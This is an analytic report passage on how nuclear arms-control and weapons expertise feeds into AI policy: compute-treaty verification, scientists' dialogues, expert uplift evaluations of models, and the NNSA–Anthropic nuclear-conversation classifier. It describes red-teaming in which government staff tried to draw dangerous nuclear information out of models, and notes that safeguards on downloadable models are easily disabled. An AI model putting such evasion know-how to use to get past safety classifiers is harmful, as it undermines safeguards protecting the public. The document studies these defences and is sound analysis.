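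Hatz's main finding is that much of this work doesn't need the two technologies to be alike. Nuclear strategy gives researchers terms, such as deterrence and stability, for describing precisely how AI competition differs from the Cold War. Failed policies provide warnings. Bold proposals for AI are also easier to discuss because serious people in the 1940s considered handing atomic energy to an international body.

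This is a good answer to critics who only list differences, but it sets a low bar. Almost any comparison will teach something if a failure to fit also counts as a lesson, and nobody needs to read about uranium to learn that software is hard to inspect. The comparison can also widen anyone's political imagination, including that of people who want a new Manhattan Project. Hatz acknowledges a further limit that Ord, Zaidi and Dafoe had raised: there has been only one nuclear age, and there is no counterfactual to compare it with.

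### Inspection within a state

Nuclear specialists have most to offer AI policy on verification, and the transfer can be tested piece by piece. Panda and McKeon complain that AI writers move freely between two different kinds of verification. The IAEA checks that a state's civilian nuclear programme really is civilian, while arms-control treaties let states check one another's weapons. The Stimson Center's slogan for the superpowers is "trust but verify", and its slogan for the international inspectors is "never trust, just verify".

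The IAEA's central task is the timely detection of the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material. Both adjectives have numbers attached. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as significant, because a state might make a first bomb from that much, and it aims to notice the loss of separated plutonium within about a month. States declare their material, and inspectors check the declarations with a simple balance:

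unaccounted material = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

With no theft and perfect measurement, the difference between recorded and measured material would be zero, but measurement is never perfect. A large reprocessing plant might separate 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, so a 1 per cent error would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also rely on cameras, seals and more frequent stocktaking.

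Now apply the method to computing power. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, concentrates on AI development that needs thousands of specialised chips, because chips are physical and inspectors can count them. In one respect they are easier to track than plutonium. Each is a separate object that can carry a serial number, so the balance has no measurement error as long as inspectors can find the chips. A significant quantity would be the number of chips that can complete a forbidden training run:

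N = C / (p × u × t)

The number of chips needed for an AI training run is the total number of operations divided by the number each chip completes during the run. If a treaty banned unannounced runs of 10²⁶ operations, and each chip could perform 10¹⁵ operations a second at 40 per cent efficiency, a violator would need about 32,000 chips to finish in 90 days or about 8,000 to finish in a year. The IAEA already plans for a similar choice, since a state can divert plutonium all at once or gradually. Monthly inspections would catch either AI run before it finished if inspectors knew where to look.

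Several parts of the IAEA system have no good counterpart in AI:

- Physics sets the amount of plutonium in a bomb, but better training methods keep reducing the computation needed for a given ability. If methods became three times as efficient each year, the 90-day run would need only about 3,600 chips after two years.
- Uranium enriched beyond the declared level leaves particles that inspectors can pick up with a cotton swab. A chip keeps no trace of last month's work unless somebody has designed it to.
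- A thief who takes plutonium leaves less of it behind. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, leaves the original in place, so the balance still comes to zero.
- Undeclared sites are a problem for both, as the IAEA discovered in Iraq in 1991, but chips give off no radiation to help a search.

The IAEA already inspects reactors that belong to companies, so private ownership is less of an obstacle than critics often suggest. The larger political difference is in who has to accept inspection. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires full safeguards only from states without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers accept some inspections voluntarily. An AI inspectorate would most need access to the United States and China, so it would have to start with countries that the IAEA largely leaves alone.

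### Checks between states

Arms-control verification starts with a protocol that the parties negotiate, and Panda and McKeon stress that verification has no standard form. Verification under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 was extremely intrusive, while the monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty works remotely, using seismometers and other sensors around the world.

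Remote monitoring carries over to AI only in part. Satellites can spot a big data centre by its buildings, cooling equipment and power supply, so two governments could probably agree on a list of large sites. But satellites may not be able to distinguish a forbidden training run from a permitted commercial workload, which can use as much electricity.

The INF inspectors faced a similar difficulty with two Soviet missiles that looked alike from the outside, the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and the SS-25, which it allowed. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, explain that experts told the missiles apart with a neutron detector, because they carried different warheads. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, say that nuclear verification generally depends on physical measurements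 that any trained expert can confirm. AI has no equivalent measurement that could reveal a harmful system before it does harm. Researchers are trying to read a network's inner workings, but their methods don't yet give evidence that all experts would accept.

Baker is more hopeful, arguing that preparation would reduce the problems of verifying AI agreements to a level that nuclear negotiators managed successfully. The preparation would include affordable ways to check hardware without exposing secrets, and an initial system with known gaps that governments could close quickly once they had the political will. Baker and the two laboratory researchers disagree less than it seems, because Baker asks whether inspectors could tell what a set of chips has been doing, while Fujimoto and Benz ask what a finished model will do. Checking the chips' past activity would be enough to verify an agreement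 limiting the size of training runs, but an agreement banning dangerous behaviour would also require predicting what models will do, and nuclear history offers little guidance on that.

The precedent on secrecy is more encouraging. Khrushchev feared that test-ban inspectors would spy, and an AI company would worry about a rival's engineers in its data centre for the same reason. Nuclear laboratories have worked on devices that measure a sealed warhead but display only a pass or a fail. Software might do this better. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, points out that human inspectors remember what they see, whereas all parties can examine a program in advance and confirm that it will transmit only the agreed result. The non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have demonstrated this by inspecting code together and running it on private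 data from more than one organisation. But these partners were willing, and a hostile government could run the agreed program on some computers while hiding others.

*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scores the strength of verification in 31 agreements, so that lessons need not rest on a few famous treaties. It came out of a two-day event in April 2026, at which about 60 arms-control professionals and students worked with historical data. The larger sample helps with the problem of having only one nuclear age to study, but it cannot show that strict inspection caused states to comply. Governments may accept intrusive inspectors only when relations have already improved, as American and Soviet leaders did in 1987.

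### Bringing the two groups of experts together

Panda and McKeon admire the technical work on AI verification but worry that the researchers behind it will not know how to turn it into a diplomatic agreement and a lasting institution. They advise AI researchers to settle definitions, which is tedious but essential, and to prepare tools now even if a treaty looks unlikely. They also want governments to have technical advisers ready. They propose an expert verification exchange between the AI and nuclear communities, and McKeon is preparing a related project.

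The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 is a useful precedent for monitoring AI. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty in 1974 limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it, partly because officials doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately. In the experiment, Soviet scientists measured an American test in Nevada, and American scientists measured a Soviet test in Kazakhstan. The treaty took effect in 1990. Engineers from rival countries could similarly test a monitoring tool on each other's data centres. However, the experiment depended on both governments already wanting the treaty to work, and an exchange between experts could not create that willingness.

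Some exchanges between the two fields have begun. The Institute for Security and Technology, a California think tank, runs an "accelerator" for mid-career national security professionals, and *Two Black Boxes* (Murphy 2026) describes the week its first participants spent in the San Francisco Bay Area. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported on a February roundtable where experts discussed what AI policy could learn from the nuclear age and how AI might reduce nuclear risks. Panda wrote one of the background papers. These meetings address the doubt that Aird's reviewer raised about translatable knowledge, since they are meant to produce people who know both subjects, not just more reports.

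Nuclear arms control may have less to teach AI policy over time. VCDNP's *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026), from a disarmament centre in Vienna, warns that stalled talks could leave future negotiators without the necessary skills. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 with no successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania, notes that the latest review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without consensus. It also describes how concern about AI has helped nuclear policy by creating some momentum for international cooperation, which has already produced modest progress on nuclear risk outside the usual arms-control talks.

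### Scientists' dialogues on the Pugwash model

AI scientists have borrowed a meeting format from the nuclear field as well as ideas about inspection. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior researchers from China and the West, much as Pugwash did with scientists from East and West. The regular participants are very highly respected computer scientists. IDAIS lists Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University as a signatory of its Oxford, Beijing and Venice statements, and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton as a signatory of the last two. Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award with Hinton, also takes part, and Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* mentions Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu.

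IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* records four meetings between 2023 and 2025. At the first, near Oxford, participants made a general call for global action. In Beijing in 2024, they recommended red lines for AI development, including limits on systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval and on systems that help people make weapons of mass destruction. In their Beijing statement, they recalled how scientists and governments had cooperated to avoid nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War. In Venice later that year, they called AI safety a "global public good" and, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, asked for emergency preparations. The Shanghai meeting in July 2025 dealt with the danger of unaligned AI.

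The organisers of the dialogues used a method that nuclear scientists had developed, which is a real spillover, but they brought in few nuclear specialists. The dialogues publish signed statements, so agreement is easier to trace than under Pugwash's confidentiality rule. An effect on policy is no easier to trace, because none of the statements binds a government or a company, and the Chinese and American scientists who signed them might have agreed on much of their content before they met.

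In July 2026, Pugwash helped organise a three-day assembly on AI and nuclear war at Castel Gandolfo, the papal estate outside Rome. Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026) lists Nobel laureates, nuclear policy experts, religious leaders, and AI industry representatives and workers among the participants, who issued the Rome Declaration. Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* notes that more than 1,300 AI developers and executives published their own appeal on 29 July, asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. The two events were thirteen days apart, but that alone is not evidence that one led to the other.

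### Doubts among nuclear specialists

Some of the sharpest critics of the analogy come from the nuclear field. In *Foreign Affairs* in 2026, Panda and Christopher David LaRoche, a fellow in Carnegie's nuclear programme, argued that the nuclear world has no equivalent of releasing a powerful, adaptable tool for the general public to use and improve. Rules that keep a weapon in a few official hands therefore give little guidance on a product with many users.

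In the podcast discussion *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) also say that the harder and more urgent task is to govern AI at home before attempting international frameworks. The problem of verification supports this order, because a government that cannot see what its own companies are training has nothing reliable to declare to a rival. The risk is that domestic rules may take years and each country may refuse to restrain its companies until others do.

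Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, and objects particularly to framing AI as a new Manhattan Project. Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Gibbons wants the US government to have time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, but in a wartime race any delay looks like losing. Gibbons does find one part of the comparison useful. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide almost alone to release a model that might eventually harm millions. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and some other nuclear-armed states require more than one person to decide. The comparison is imperfect, since a model does its harm later, through the people who misuse it,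 but the case for requiring a second person's approval doesn't depend on how quickly the harm occurs.

*Today's AI Threat*, a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by Stanford's security centre, argues that nuclear winter is a better model for the threat from AI than a nuclear blast. It responds to the 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. The article argues that this comparison invites people to imagine AI as a sudden blast, and repeats the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and crops fail in countries far from the fighting, through a chain of effects that scientists find hard to predict. The article describes AI as a similar disruption to global systems, already visible in disinformation and declining trust.

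That correction draws on more nuclear expertise than the analogy it replaces, because it uses what scientists learned about nuclear war after the 1950s. It would also shift policy attention from a single forbidden threshold to the resilience of food, power and information systems. But governments have to prepare for fast damage as well as slow damage, because an engineered pathogen or a large cyberattack on a power grid would look more like an attack than like a gradual change in the climate.

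### The case for asking them anyway

Jones (2025) accepts most of these objections in *From nuclear stability to AI safety*, written for the European Leadership Network, a security think tank. Jones grants that states do not control AI as they control warheads, that reliable verification tools are missing, and that AI is harder to contain. Jones still wants nuclear experts involved, because they know how to build norms between competitors and manage the risk of escalation. Jones suggests that they could help AI companies refine their voluntary safety policies, invite company staff to unofficial diplomatic meetings, and compare chip export controls with the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal group of countries that coordinates rules on nuclear exports.

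Jones is less convincing in crediting nuclear governance with preventing any further use of nuclear weapons. Deterrence or luck could also explain why none were used, and nobody can test what would have happened during the Cold War without the treaties. The article also serves nuclear experts' interests by urging them to claim a role in a fast-growing field. The argument for consulting them is stronger for particular skills, such as drafting definitions that hostile lawyers cannot evade or planning an inspection that reveals no more than necessary.

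Fujimoto and Benz would give AI researchers the leading role. They agree that arms control has reduced past dangers but think its current methods are inadequate for advanced AI, so someone who understands the models has to develop new methods. They also suggest it may be too early for AI arms control. In the meantime, countries could use confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without limiting anyone's arsenal.

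The United States and China may be close to having an incident line for AI risk. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that US officials had announced plans for one, although the two countries' presidents ended their September 2026 summit without a formal AI agreement. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their leaders could exchange messages. The case for such a line depends very little on AI models resembling warheads, because its purpose is to let one government ask another what has just happened.

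## Weapons specialists at work with AI companies

Each time AI companies finish a model, they have to find out whether it could help someone make a weapon. Their engineers can read a model's answers about a pathogen or a bomb, but they usually can't tell whether the answers are right or would help anyone overcome the difficulties that have stopped real weapons makers. So the companies ask microbiologists, chemists and nuclear weapons scientists to assess the answers.

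### From a threat to a threshold

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes test results and safeguards and provides a detailed example of this work in biology and chemistry. The work begins by setting out who the attacker might be, what they already know and where attempts to make a weapon usually fail. Weapons specialists help most with identifying where attempts fail. In one of the two cases Anthropic considers, people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, use a model to produce a known weapon. In the other, a well-funded team develops a new weapon and uses the model in place of one of the few experts in the world who could help.

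The next step is to choose tests that resemble the hard parts of this work without creating a hazard. The company provides a version of the model without most of its trained refusals, since otherwise a low score might only mean that the model had declined to answer. The specialists help design the tasks, some of which are defensive. In one exercise, five biologists with doctorates worked with experts in using language models, and had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the five teams included specialists in plant disease, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from those of the generalists. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but there was no comparison group working without it to test that impression.

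Some tests of the model can be graded automatically. On a set of virology questions that include images, the model scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.22. But answering questions is different from succeeding in a laboratory, and Anthropic plans to retire another automated test because it doubts that the scores reflect what would work in practice. It therefore also asks experts to work through long scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. With so few raters, the result may depend on whom the company invites.

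Finally, the company sets a threshold for each threat and decides whether the model has crossed it. Anthropic found it hard to be sure whether its model had crossed the first threshold, so it assumed that it had. It judged that the model had not crossed the second, because the model had few new ideas and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. Anthropic still kept the stricter biological safeguards it had put on an earlier model. Three weeks later, it reached the same verdict and kept the same safeguards for another model, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. The experts' ratings were part of the evidence for these decisions, but outsiders can't tell whether different ratings would have changed them.

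### Anthropic and the nuclear weapons agency

Nuclear weapons knowledge is harder for a private company to test for, because the law forbids many of the people who could judge a model's answers from discussing them. In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Energy Department agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the pilot was taking place in a top secret environment and was to run until February 2025 and include a newer model. Agency staff tried to make the models reveal dangerous information and could check the answers against information that Anthropic's staff were not allowed to see.

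After a year of this testing, Anthropic and the NNSA worked with the Energy Department's national laboratories to develop a classifier, which is software that sorts text into categories, as a spam filter does with email. It separates worrying conversations about nuclear subjects from harmless ones. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) dates the announcement to 21 August 2025. The NNSA listed warning signs that distinguish weapons development from talk about energy, medicine or policy, and kept the list's secrecy level low enough for Anthropic's staff to read it. Anthropic built the classifier from that list.

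To test the classifier, the NNSA and Anthropic needed conversations that both could look at. The NNSA couldn't share secrets and Anthropic wanted to protect its users' data, so they used invented conversations, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly, and Anthropic made adjustments.

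In the preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the weapons queries, raised no false alarms and was right 96.2 per cent of the time overall. These figures imply that most of the test conversations were harmful ones:

harmful share = (1 − 0.962) / (1 − 0.948) ≈ 0.73

False alarms matter much more in real use, where harmful conversations are rare. If the test had about 300 conversations, only about 80 were harmless, and classifying all 80 correctly is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of 3 or 4 per cent. Suppose the rate is 1 per cent and one nuclear conversation in a thousand is dangerous. Out of 100,000 nuclear conversations, the classifier would then catch about 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and flag about 1,000 harmless ones. Anthropic got false alarms when it tried the classifier on a share of real conversations, because people were asking about nuclear weapons in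 the Middle East news. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless.

This arrangement is good evidence of a changed decision. Anthropic now monitors conversations with a classifier that relies on the NNSA's list, and the company would have struggled to write such a list without access to secrets. The evidence that the classifier has stopped anyone dangerous is much weaker. The success Anthropic describes involved its own testers, who entered worrying prompts without knowing the classifier was running.

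Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, calls the effort "security theater". Khlaaf argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. This doubt is reasonable, though the classifier might still be useful if a model could combine public facts in a dangerous way. Nuclear security specialists have given another reason to think that knowledge is not the main obstacle.

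### The Vienna workshops and the Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI companies, has a nuclear workstream that is meant to produce shared descriptions of threats, tests and safeguards. In 2025 the Forum paid for a series of workshops with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Lackner and Kara, 2025) describes two online meetings, in July and October, between people from the AI industry and international nuclear security experts, along with separate consultations. Lackner used to work on nuclear security at the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Kara is an AI safety researcher with industry experience.

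Without classified information, the participants couldn't say much about whether a model might help to design a weapon, so they discussed the security of civilian nuclear materials and facilities instead. This was a sensible choice, because a terrorist group's main obstacle is getting the material, which states guard heavily. The participants considered theft of this material and sabotage of a facility the worst outcomes. They thought a model would help an attacker mainly by collecting and combining scattered public information, although some pointed out that older software can also sift large amounts of data.

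The Frontier Model Forum published its own findings, *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security*, on 30 January 2026. The Forum sees AI mainly as accelerating existing threats, and suggests that testing and strengthening the defences of nuclear sites may make more sense than concentrating on what models can do. It says that knowledge that is dangerous in itself is easier to identify in biology and chemistry.

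This conclusion is convenient for an association of AI companies. Lackner and Kara, whose project received money from the Forum, also expect the nuclear side to carry most of the burden, but they give a good reason. Some developers publish their models for anyone to download, and a malicious user can easily disable the safeguards on those models, so nuclear operators have to prepare for attackers with AI whatever the leading companies do. Lackner and Kara also want developers to stop their models from reconstructing sensitive details about facilities.

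So far the outputs are two publications. The Forum says it may next develop shared threat descriptions and tests that need no classified information. Neither publication names a company that changed a model or a nuclear operator that changed a rule because of the workshops. Anthropic said it would share its approach to the classifier with the Forum. A second company building something similar with the NNSA would be a more convincing result than another workshop.

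### The Washington meetings

The Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk and paid for the project, organised a broader series of six roundtables and six policymaker briefings between 2025 and 2026. The roundtables covered nuclear command, biology, cyber operations, military use, very advanced AI, and the links between these subjects. More than 300 people from government, universities, think tanks, foundations and AI companies took part. Just over 60 agreed to be listed publicly. The list includes nuclear analysts, biosecurity researchers and the head of the Frontier Model Forum, but nobody from a leading AI developer.

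The biology roundtable met on 12 June 2025, with more than 50 experts and staff from two congressional offices. Participants worried that testing had fallen behind the technology. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), one participant said that research shaping policy in 2025 had been published in 2024 and used models from 2022. Participants also noted that a good written answer may be of little use to someone without laboratory skill. They recommended several layers of defence, including checks by companies that make DNA to order, which would still work if a model's safeguards failed.

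At the nuclear roundtable in February 2026, several speakers complained that policymakers often don't know enough about current models to write precise rules, and that developers often don't know how nuclear forces operate or how leaders make decisions in a crisis. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) records broad support for testing operators together with the AI they use, instead of testing the model alone. Participants thought AI that supports launch decisions was far riskier than AI used in research and development, and one panellist argued that slowness in a crisis can be useful because it leaves time for diplomacy.

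The final report came out in May. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), the Federation applied a formula from national security to AI:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

The formula helps policymakers see where they could intervene, for example by making a target less vulnerable when they can't stop an attacker. The Federation doesn't put numbers into it, and acknowledges that the first two factors may be hard to separate if people lose control of an AI system, since weak oversight would then create the threat. It recommends that governments build their own technical expertise and capacity to test models, so they don't have to rely on companies' assurances.

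This is evidence of meetings and access to policymakers. Senator Edward Markey and Representative Donald Bacon contributed to the nuclear roundtable, but the Federation doesn't trace any vote, rule or company policy to the project. Some of its recommendations already had support elsewhere. The White House, for instance, had published a framework for checking DNA orders in 2024.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative also works on AI and biology, and Jaime Yassif, a vice-president of its biological programme, took part in the Federation's project. In 2023 the Initiative published a study that drew on interviews with more than 30 specialists and recommended an international forum on AI and biology. The Initiative now runs such a forum. It also supports managed access, in which developers let only vetted researchers use the biological tools most open to misuse. The Federation lists managed access among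 its policy options, and Anthropic practises a version of it by relaxing some of Mythos 5.1's biological safeguards for vetted life scientists. Anthropic may not have got the idea from the Initiative, since software companies had long restricted sensitive products to approved customers.

### What the older fields receive from AI

Money now passes from the AI field to the nuclear field. The companies' association paid for the work in Vienna, and an organisation best known for its campaigns on AI paid the Federation. The money helps a field that has lost large donors, but it was for work on AI and did not increase any budget for tracking missiles or securing uranium.

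Evaluation methods are moving the same way. On 3 December 2026, the AI company Scale AI and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, released a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) on nuclear policy. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) presents it as a way to examine how models respond before officials use them to inform real decisions. The policy specialists contributed their knowledge of the subject to a method from the AI field. Nuclear laboratories are also using AI models. In July 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced that it was giving about 10,000 scientists and other staff at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, whose work includes nuclear deterrence, access to Claude. The laboratory's decision to buy a tool doesn't show that it thinks differently about nuclear risk.

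Forecasting is a less clear case. People worried about AI took up forecasting tournaments early, and AI forecasting was one of the four sites Ahmed and colleagues studied, but the modern method owes much to research for American intelligence agencies. The Forecasting Research Institute has since applied it to nuclear war and pandemics. In a 2024 study with Open Nuclear Network, the median nuclear expert put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe with more than 10 million deaths by 2045 at 5 per cent, while forecasters with strong records put it at 1 per cent. The next year the Institute asked biologists and forecasters when AI would match a team of virologists on a difficult test. Most said after 2030, although a model had apparently already done so. Such surveys give the older fields estimates to debate, and the second shows how badly specialists in one subject can misjudge progress in another.

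The civilian nuclear industry has long published a great deal about its plants in licence applications, environmental studies and court cases, and AI has also drawn attention to this practice. The volume used to protect the information, because few people could work through so many technical documents. Lackner and Kara want governments to reconsider how much to release. But people who live near a reactor also use these documents to check on its operator, and secrecy would make that harder.

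### What gets in the way

Because of secrecy, specialists often have to choose between studying the most useful questions and discussing their work openly. The NNSA could ask directly whether a model helps with weapons, but outsiders can't examine its evidence. The Vienna group could publish its reasoning only because it avoided weapons design. According to the Forum, companies without realistic information about threats will struggle to design good tests or set sensible thresholds. Governments sometimes keep even the testing procedure secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 and had still not released it in September.

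The fields also differ in how openly they publish. Nuclear weapons designers keep their work secret by default, biologists normally publish their methods so that others can repeat them, and many AI researchers post their work online as soon as it is ready. The Frontier Model Forum promises on its *AI-Nuclear Workstream* page that experts will review anything before it is published, because publishing might reveal dangerous information or draw attention to it. This is prudent, but it leaves other scientists with little to check. Participants in the Federation's biology roundtable suggested publishing general findings and sharing sensitive details through protected channels. That would help only if someone independent of the companies could use those channels.

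Companies decide who gets to test their models, for how long and on what terms. Anthropic ran most of its tests of Mythos 5.1 itself. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days, and Anthropic could review and edit its summary before METR approved the final text. METR was testing whether the model could speed up AI research, but an outside weapons specialist would depend on the company in the same way. METR discloses these conditions, so readers can take them into account.

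Governments can block access as well. In September 2026 the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the UK's AI Security Institute tested them (Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Earlier that year, a dispute unrelated to the classifier put Anthropic's work with the NNSA in doubt. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude without limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and at the end of February the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using its technology, as O'Brien and Toropin reported for the Associated Press. An NNSA spokesperson then told the trade publication Exchange Monitor that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's technology (Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications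 for NNSA*).

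## People who change fields and the funders behind them

A presidential order can end an arrangement like the one between Anthropic and the NNSA, but a company that has hired someone from a weapons laboratory keeps that person's knowledge and judgement. When people change fields to work outside government and industry, one of a few foundations usually pays for the new job.

### What a person brings

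Experts know things that nobody has written down. In the 2000s American engineers tried to resume making Fogbank, a secret material inside one type of warhead, after a gap of more than a decade. The government had kept few records, and almost everyone who had made the material had retired or left. When the engineers recreated the old process, the product still wasn't right. They found that modern cleaning methods removed an impurity in the original ingredients that the material needed. The original workers hadn't known about the impurity either, and had repeated what worked.

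Diplomats also learn things by practice, such as which inspection demands the other side's generals will refuse. The Arms Control Association laments in *The Vanishing Infrastructure of Arms Control* (2026) that the US government has lost trained personnel, routines and professional relationships that it needs before talks even begin. Gross points out in *The Quiet Erosion of Nuclear Expertise in an Age of Competing Crises* that arms treaties trained generations of inspectors, who are now ageing out of the field. If an AI institute hired one of them, their experience in negotiating access to secretive sites would be useful at a data centre, but their skill with a neutron detector would not.

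Contacts lose value faster. A former Pentagon official knows whom to phone for perhaps one or two administrations before many of those people have retired or changed jobs. Nuclear contacts may also be the wrong ones, since few people in a foreign ministry's disarmament section make decisions about computer chips.

A security clearance loses its value fastest of all. In the United States it ends with the job that required it, and after a long gap the government usually investigates the person again. The duty of secrecy, however, lasts for life. A former weapons designer may not even correct a published error about warheads for new colleagues, so Anthropic needed the NNSA's own list of warning signs and could not have got the same information by hiring a retired designer.

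Reputation transfers most easily between fields, because the new audience usually can't check it. For example, a minister who has never read a machine learning paper can still recognise the name of a weapons laboratory.

### Five careers

Jason Matheny began in public health and in 2007 published an article on reducing the risk of human extinction. In 2009 he joined IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence agencies. There he started a forecasting tournament that produced much of the method researchers now apply to nuclear war and pandemics, and he became the agency's director in 2015. In 2019 he founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. After working in the White House, he became president of RAND, a large policy research organisation, in July 2022.

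In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND more than $15 million, largely for work on AI and biosecurity. In January 2024 RAND published an experiment in which teams planned a biological attack with or without help from a language model. The experiment found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. Jason Matheny, RAND's president, moved easily between subjects, and he seems to have brought to each job a knowledge of how to fund research that officials would use.

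Jaime Yassif has spent most of her career on biology, though she has worked in organisations with nuclear origins. At the Pentagon she helped oversee Cooperative Threat Reduction, which Congress had created to deal with Soviet warheads. Open Philanthropy then hired her to lead its work on biosecurity and pandemics, and she managed about $40 million in grants there. She later joined the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a recipient of Open Philanthropy's biosecurity funding. She also helped set up an international body in Geneva that encourages DNA suppliers to check orders. Her expertise hardly changed fields, because a nuclear organisation had already built a biological programme that needed it.

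Christian Ruhl's move from nuclear work to biosecurity was a generalist's choice among several familiar subjects, though it looks at first like a clearer case of someone leaving the nuclear field. Coefficient Giving's staff page, *Christian Ruhl*, lists earlier jobs at Perry World House and then at Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving. Ruhl managed Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund and wrote about nuclear war and crisis hotlines. In April 2025 Ruhl spoke for Founders Pledge at the launch of a new group of nuclear funders, and two months later joined Open Philanthropy's biosecurity team. By then Ruhl had already written a long report on biosecurity and a study of germ-killing ultraviolet light.

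Some of Ruhl's nuclear work continued after the move. Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report* describes a $400,000 grant for research on how to stop a nuclear war after it has begun, which grew directly out of Ruhl's study of the question. The report also names Ruhl as joint leader of the fund for 2025 and part of 2026, so the move may have been less complete than the staff page suggests. Either way, the nuclear field kept Ruhl's written idea and a team working on it, but lost some of Ruhl's attention.

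People also leave AI for biology. Conor McGurk helped found the Safe AI Forum, the non-profit that organises the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and in August 2025 became chief of staff of Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team, according to the funder's profile, *Conor McGurk*. That job probably draws more on experience of running an organisation than on anything specific to AI.

Only Jason Pruet went from a nuclear weapons laboratory to an AI company. Pruet, a physicist, directed the National Security AI Office at Los Alamos, so he was already an AI specialist and knew the nuclear laboratories from the inside before he moved. By July 2026 he was at OpenAI, and *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) shows him on a panel about AI in nuclear weapon systems at the Nobel laureates' assembly that month. The panel is evidence that OpenAI has someone who can talk to nuclear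 experts in public, but not that Pruet changed any decision inside the company.

Open Philanthropy employed three of these five people and paid for much of the work that Matheny led. One donor with interests in both AI and biology therefore partly shaped four of the careers, so they cannot show how often people change fields without such a donor. The careers are also conspicuous, and a nuclear analyst who took a compliance job at an AI company would be much harder to find.

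### Nuclear risk as a training ground

In *Nuclear Risk Overview* (March 2022), Aldred argued that some people who wanted to work on AI policy should work on nuclear risk first. Aldred was recruiting for the nuclear part of a summer fellowship at the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative, which trained new researchers.

The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours had warned that it was very hard to enter long-term AI governance as a researcher without quickly becoming one of the top 30 or so people in it. The subject was also so new that a beginner might spend a summer listing possible questions without answering any. Nuclear risk had plenty of well-defined questions and few people from the existential-risk community working on them. Aldred counted about 12 full-time equivalents, two-thirds of them at ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a disaster. The argument was that a beginner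 in nuclear risk could therefore produce something useful in a summer while learning to do research.

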